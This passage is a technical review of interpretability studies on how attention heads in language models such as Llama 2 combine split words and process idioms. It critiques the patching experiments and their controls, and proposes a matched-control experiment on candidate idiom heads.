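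He and colleagues also show that parts of a model can together identify one exact input even when each part responds to many. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. A group of heads could identify an idiom in the same way, with each head also responding to many phrases that aren't idioms.

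A head can contribute to several tasks and share each of them with other heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a small model in which three heads jointly solve two prediction tasks. All three contribute to both tasks, but one contributes negatively to the first and positively to the second. Averaging that head's effect over the two tasks could make it appear to do nothing.

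To test whether a group of heads shares a job, the tester can count the idioms that at least one head in the group responds to. The tester must count the comparison phrases the same way, because a group has more chances to respond than a single head. If each of four heads responds independently to 5% of matched phrases, at least one will respond to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The tester must also choose the group using different idioms from the ones being counted, because a model with 1,024 heads has about 46 billion possible groups of four, and some will cover almost any list of 200 phrases by luck.

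## Two worked cases: split words and idioms

Split words are easier to test than idioms. A tester can look up whether the tokenizer splits a word, and can split a word by hand and compare the result with the whole word. Some heads that researchers have linked to idioms may do the same job as the heads that join pieces of words, so the work on split words is also relevant to idioms.

### Splitting words by hand

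When a word is split into pieces, the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Researchers call this detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied it in Llama 2 7B, using words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They split each word by hand, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They then measured the cosine similarity, in the second-to-last layer, between the model's vector at the last piece and its vector for the whole word. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

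The similarity predicts how the model treats the split word. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

Each pair in the experiment has one split that works and one that fails. In some pairs, the two words share their last token. For example, "po" + "or" has a similarity of 0.91 to "poor", while "err" + "or" has a similarity of only 0.48 to "error". In other pairs, the words share their first token, as in "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), which both begin with "fo". There are more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

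Sharing the last token is a strict control. At "or", both runs have the same current token at the same position, so any difference must come from the first token, and only attention can carry information from that token to "or". When a pair shares its first token instead, attention has almost the same information to copy in both runs, so any difference mostly reflects how the feed-forward network combines that information with the last token.

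To locate the difference, Busigin and Pinter used patching, which moves part of the model's activity from one run to another. They ran the model on "po" + "or" and saved the output of one layer's attention at "or". They then ran it on "err" + "or", inserted the saved output at the same place, and let the later layers continue as usual. If the saved output carries what the model needs to build "poor", the final vector should move towards "poor", even though the input says "error". The measure is

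share of the gap closed = (similarity after patching − similarity before) / (similarity in the successful split − similarity before)

Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits averaged 0.91, so the patch closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%, more than patching any other single component in any layer. Inserting the output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the failed run.

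For pairs that share their first token, patching the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. The heads deliver the first piece of the word, and the feed-forward network does most of the combining with the last piece.

### Ordinary word pairs as a comparison class

To test whether layer 1 does the same for any two neighbouring tokens, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, in pairs that share the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token stands for "the cat", so they scored both kinds of input by similarity to the other run's final vector. On this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary sequences.

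This is good evidence that layer 1 has a specialised role. The intervention, layer and number of tokens were the same, but the effect was about eight times as large for split words as for ordinary sequences. In ordinary sequences, most of the first word's influence must reach the final vector another way, probably through attention in later layers.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers selected the split words so that one member of each pair succeeded and the other failed by a wide margin, and they had no equivalent way to select ordinary pairs. The two classes also differ in more than whether the tokens form one word. Llama's tokenizer marks tokens that begin a word, such as "cat" but not "ble", and layer 1 could respond to this mark alone. Pairs such as "hot dog" would make a useful third class, because the second token starts a new word but the two still have to be combined.

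### Three heads in layer 1

Busigin and Pinter then patched the output of individual heads before the output projection. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 patched together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% expected from adding the separate effects. The remaining 14 points of the layer's 53% are spread over the other 29 heads.

A ranking of single heads would therefore put head 27 at the top and could easily miss the other two. But the 39% needs to be compared with the results for other groups of three. There are 406 ways to combine head 27 with two of the other 29 heads, few enough to test all of them. If many of these groups also close about 39%, heads 24 and 28 aren't special, and the result mostly reflects how the model responds when several heads change together.

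The more important missing control is a test of head 27 alone on ordinary sequences. The researchers ran this control only for the whole layer, so the 6.2% figure includes all 32 heads and doesn't give the effect of head 27. That effect is probably small, because other heads would have to cancel a large one. But even a small effect wouldn't establish that head 27 is specialised.

Suppose head 27 copies the previous token on all text, and the feed-forward network uses the copy mainly when the current token continues a word. Patching head 27 would then have a large effect on split words and a small one on ordinary sequences, even though the head does the same thing on both. The specialised component would be the feed-forward network. To rule this out, a tester has to measure the head's output on both kinds of input, as well as the effect of patching the head.

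Some of the published results fit this generic explanation. The effect of the three heads depends almost entirely on the value vectors at the first token. Replacing their queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, so where the heads attend is not what separates "poor" from "error". Busigin and Pinter also measured how similar each head's output is when two words share their first token but not their second:

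| Layer 1 | Same first token | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |
| All heads together | 0.948 | 0.739 |

Head 27 writes almost the same vector after "fo", whatever the second token is, as a previous-token head would. However, cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. The inputs contain only an opening marker and the two pieces of the word. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, as it is in many models, the head's attention to the first piece can change without changing the direction of its output. A head that attends strongly to "fo" before "lder" and weakly before "od" could therefore still score 0.998. Comparing the lengths of the outputs would distinguish such a head from a previous-token head.

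A full test of head 27 would therefore measure its output and patch it on split words, ordinary pairs and meaningless combinations of pieces, and would do the same for the other 31 heads in the layer. Huang argues that an ablation result from a single head needs matched controls and held-out data, and the same applies here. The held-out half should contain different tokens as well as different words, because dozens of pairs ending in the token "or" wouldn't be independent.

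The layer result also doesn't hold for every model. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the analysis on 12 models, patching the whole residual stream at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, layer 7 in GPT-2 XL and layer 10 in OPT-6.7B. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, combine the pieces in the first few layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position take longer. A tester who looked for joining heads only in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL would probably find little.

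### Words that the tokenizer really splits

The method needs a single-token form of each word as a reference, and the hand-split words all have one. Rare words, technical terms and names often don't. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied such words in the same model, using 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles. They measured the attention from the second token to the first and, as a control, from single-token words to the token before them.

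Both measurements involve the previous token, so a previous-token head would score about the same on each. Attention was higher for the split words in layers 1 and 2, and lower in layers 3 to 17. The increase in layer 1 agrees with the patching results and extends them to natural text. The later decrease suggests that the first piece matters less once the model has combined the two. Because the two effects have opposite signs, an average over the whole model could hide both.

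The measurements are averages over the 32 heads in each layer. If a single head gave the first token 0.5 more attention for split words, the layer's average would rise by 0.016, the same as if every head gave it 0.016 more. The control words also differ from the split words in frequency, since tokenizers usually keep common words whole. A head that attends to rare tokens could contribute to the difference.

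Kaplan and colleagues built a better comparison class for another experiment. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 words, keeping tokens in the positions where they usually occur, so "ing", for example, stays at the end. The nonwords therefore resemble real words in their token frequencies and in the marks that show where a word begins. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords by the model's vector at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers, improved between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% in layer 13.

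These nonwords would be a good control for head 27. If the model hardly distinguishes words from nonwords before layer 2, a head in layer 1 probably responds to both. The head could still be specialised for tokens that continue a word, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than that it recognises words.

Words split into three or more tokens help to rule out previous-token heads. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compared 16-token sequences ending in a four-token word with sequences that don't. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first token, three positions back. This pattern was absent from the other sequences, so the head doesn't simply attend to the previous token or to a fixed position. It seems to attend to the start of the current word.

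This is stronger evidence about a single head than a layer average, but it shows only where the head attends. Lad and colleagues write that such heads contribute solely to building multi-token words. Comparing two kinds of sequence can't support "solely", because that would require searching other text too. The evidence also includes no ablation of the head, so we don't know whether the model uses what the head copies.

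Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces of long words pass information along, which a score based on attention from the last piece to the first would miss. In five-token words, each middle piece mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer later with each position. Replacing the vectors at all the middle pieces with those from a failed split reduced the similarity at the last piece by up to 21%. A chain of previous-token heads in successive layers could produce this pattern without any head attending directly from the end of the word to its start.

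### Heads that copy whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied a later stage, in which the model copies a word it has already put together. An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, but the researchers looked for heads that copy a whole word or name at once, which they call concept induction heads.

The researchers' example is "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again, so that the word should come next. They saved each head's output just before the word was due to repeat, and inserted it into a prompt whose first half had different tokens. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the second token, after "w". A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" but would not be expected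 to promote "ax".

A control experiment replaced the word with random tokens. Some heads also promoted the second random token, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest for real names. This control removes the meaning but keeps the task and the number of tokens the same. It doesn't separate meaning from familiarity, because the tokens of a name often occur together and random tokens don't.

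The ablations are more informative. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, and removed either the top concept heads or the top token-copying heads. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying, while removing token-copying heads damaged the copying of nonsense but not translation. Neither general damage to the model nor a difference in task difficulty can explain opposite results like these. The results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

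Concept heads are probably not specialised for split words. When the researchers used only single-token words, removing concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, although the difference was smaller. The heads seem to be specialised for word meanings, and split words made them easier to find because copying a whole split word is different from copying a single token. The two groups of heads also lie at different depths, with concept heads mostly in the early-to-middle layers, so it would be useful to add a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

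The division isn't complete either. Head 2 of layer 11 in Llama 2 7B ranked third for copying tokens, but it also gave considerable attention to the ends of multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

### Idioms in translation models

Dankers and colleagues found stronger attention within figurative phrases in an earlier generation of translation models. The part of these models that reads the English sentence has six layers with eight heads each. When processing a phrase, it can also attend to the words that come after it, which a text-generating model can't do.

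The researchers also found that figurative phrases attended less to the surrounding sentence. To check that the attention weights reflected real influence, they prevented other tokens from attending to a noun in the phrase. This changed the vectors of the phrase's other words more when the phrase was figurative. Blocking a noun outside the phrase changed them less. The models therefore seem to process a figurative phrase more as a unit, but these averages can't show whether a few heads are responsible.

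The models also translated between 76% and 82% of figurative phrases word for word, depending on the language. A head that processed only figurative meaning would have had little effect on most of these translations.

A further experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effect of idioms from that of word frequency. Dankers and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether the model would paraphrase a figurative phrase or translate it literally, then removed the information the classifiers used from the model's vectors. Between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases became literal translations, with an average of 35% over the seven languages. When they instead removed information about how common the phrase's words were, 27% to 34% of the paraphrases became literal, with an average of 31%. The researchers take this as a sign that idiomatic translations are fragile. It also makes the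 change to literal translation weak evidence that the removed information was specifically about idioms.

### Why idioms are harder than split words

A tester can make a split word unfamiliar by cutting it where the tokenizer wouldn't. The model has rarely seen "ta" followed by "ble" as separate tokens, so a head is unlikely to have stored that pair. Many idioms are familiar as whole phrases, and a tester can't similarly make "spill the beans" unfamiliar while keeping it an ordinary idiom.

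The last word is often predictable too. In "spill the", the model's vector at "the" may already contain a prediction of "beans". A head that attends from "beans" to "the" could then pick up information about the whole idiom without attending to "spill". Its attention pattern would look like a previous-token head's, but the information it copies would be specific to the idiom.

A third difficulty is that an idiom's meaning depends on context. "Po" + "or" always makes "poor", so the model's own vector for "poor" is a natural standard of success. "Kick the bucket" has two meanings and no single token whose vector could serve as the standard. Gomes used a paraphrase instead, comparing "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy". By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.45 for versions with one word changed. This is enough to show that the model recognises the idiom,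 but a paraphrase is a looser standard. Part of the similarity may come from the shared words "That was", and a phrase's vector can move towards "easy" without the model having selected the figurative meaning.

### Three studies of heads and idioms

Oh and colleagues come closest to testing individual heads for idioms. They selected the top 20 heads among those whose removal weakened the figurative reading. They then took these heads' outputs from a sentence with an idiom and inserted them while the model processed a literal paraphrase. On average, the total probability of the figurative continuations rose by 0.17 and that of the literal ones fell by 0.29. Inserting outputs from random components changed both by less than 0.01.

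The random heads were a poor match for the selected heads because most were in later layers. Of the 20 selected heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, compared with 4 of the 20 random heads. Another 14 random heads are in layers 5 to 14, where removing even the entire attention output at the idiom had little or no effect. Random heads from those layers would therefore have had almost no effect, however the idiom heads had been chosen. The researchers also patched the early feed-forward networks along with the selected heads. Those networks had large effects of their own, so the heads may account for only part of the result.

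Results also vary a lot around the averages. The rise of 0.17 has a standard deviation of 0.49. If the patch had never lowered the figurative probability, every change would lie between 0 and 1, and with a mean of 0.17 the standard deviation couldn't exceed 0.38. The patch must therefore have made the figurative continuations less likely for some idioms, and a response rate would show how many.

All the idioms appear in variants of one sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", and Oh and colleagues report no held-out idioms. They also selected the heads using only idiom sentences. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses some of these heads for idioms, but it doesn't measure how selective any one head is.

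The heads are in early layers, so they may combine nearby tokens of any kind, not just those in idioms. Lad and colleagues found that attention in early layers is mostly local by measuring how much of it goes to the previous five tokens in ordinary text. A head that moves information from "kick" to "bucket" may also move it from "ta" to "ble". Removing such a head would make the figurative meaning less likely even if the head isn't specialised for idioms, because the model can't recognise the idiom at "bucket" without information about "kick". An easy way to check this would be to test the 20 heads on split words and nonwords.

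The layer 2 head in Gomes's study of Gemma 2 2B mattered for six of eight idioms, which gives a 95% Wilson interval from 41% to 93% for idioms in general. The interval assumes that the idioms were a random sample and that the head was chosen beforehand, but neither was true. Each result is also the largest effect among several word substitutions, which tends to make a head look more important. The study doesn't compare the head with random heads.

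Its most useful result for selectivity is the strength of the match between the last word's query and the verb's key in that head:

| Idiom | Original phrase | Last word replaced | Verb replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | 72 | 66 | 28 |
| hit the sack | 81 | 50 | 34 |
| missed the boat | 70 | 30 | 29 |
| faced the music | 81 | −3 | 27 |

The replacement columns are averages over two similar words, such as "buckets" and "pail" for "bucket". When the last word changes, the match disappears for "faced the music" but hardly falls for "kicked the bucket". Gomes concludes that any bucket-like word is enough to draw the head's attention to "kicked". The head is therefore much worse at distinguishing "kicked the bucket", the best-known of the four idioms, from "kicked the pail" than at distinguishing the other three from their altered versions. Gomes attributes this to several heads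 sharing the work, so that no single head has to be precise. Gomes also expects each head to have many roles, since the model has only eight heads per layer.

*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models for an idiom in one language that means the same as an idiom in another, with or without an English definition in the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the differences between the two conditions were concentrated more in particular heads than in whole layers, and better answers went with stronger attention to the definition. This is a correlation, and it concerns heads that read definitions, which might respond in the same way to the definition of a word that isn't an idiom, such as "carburettor". Qwen3-8B was also weak at the underlying task. Given four options, it chose the equivalent idiom about 31% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 38% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

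### An experiment on idiom heads

None of the three studies compares a head's response to idioms with its response to equally familiar literal phrases, so the evidence that any head is specialised for idioms is still missing. The 20 heads that Oh and colleagues selected are good candidates for this comparison. The model is openly available, and because the selection is complete, any idiom outside the original 245 counts as held-out.

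The experiment needs five kinds of input, because each likely explanation predicts a different pattern of responses:

| What the head does | Figurative idiom | Same idiom, literal | Familiar literal phrase | Unfamiliar phrase | Split word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects nearby tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joins pieces of words | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recognises familiar phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
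| Recognises idioms as expressions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Responds to figurative use | Yes | No | No | No | No |

"Miss the train" is a familiar literal phrase, and "paint the train" is an unfamiliar one. The phrases need to be matched as usual on token frequency, length and position. Real heads will respond at some rate rather than always or never, and a head may match two rows, for example if it both joins pieces of words and recognises familiar phrases.

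The tester would first record how much the idiom's earlier tokens contribute to each head's output at the last word. Patching would then show whether the model uses that output. As with split words, the tester could pair "spill the beans" with "cook the beans", insert one head's output at "beans" from the first phrase into the second, and measure how far the final vector moves towards that of the first. They would then repeat this with a familiar literal phrase, pairing "miss the train" with "paint the train". A head that closes 10% of the gap between the two final vectors for idioms and 9% for familiar literal phrases probably serves familiar phrases in general, while one that closes 10% and 1% is much more specific to idioms.

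The control heads should come from the same layers as the candidates. Layer 0 has eight of the 20 candidates and 24 other heads to draw from, and layer 1 has six candidates and 26 other heads.

The number of available idioms will probably limit the comparison between figurative and literal uses. *IdioLink* has 107 idioms with texts for both uses. Suppose a head responds to 60% of the figurative uses and 40% of the literal ones. If the two groups are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24/107 + 0.24/107), or 6.7 percentage points, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. A Bonferroni correction for 20 heads lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so a gap of 20 points would fall just short of significance. With 200 idioms, the standard error would fall to 4.9 points and the same gap would be well within the threshold. Comparing the two uses idiom by idiom could also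 make the test more sensitive, if a head that responds to one use of an idiom tends to respond to the other.
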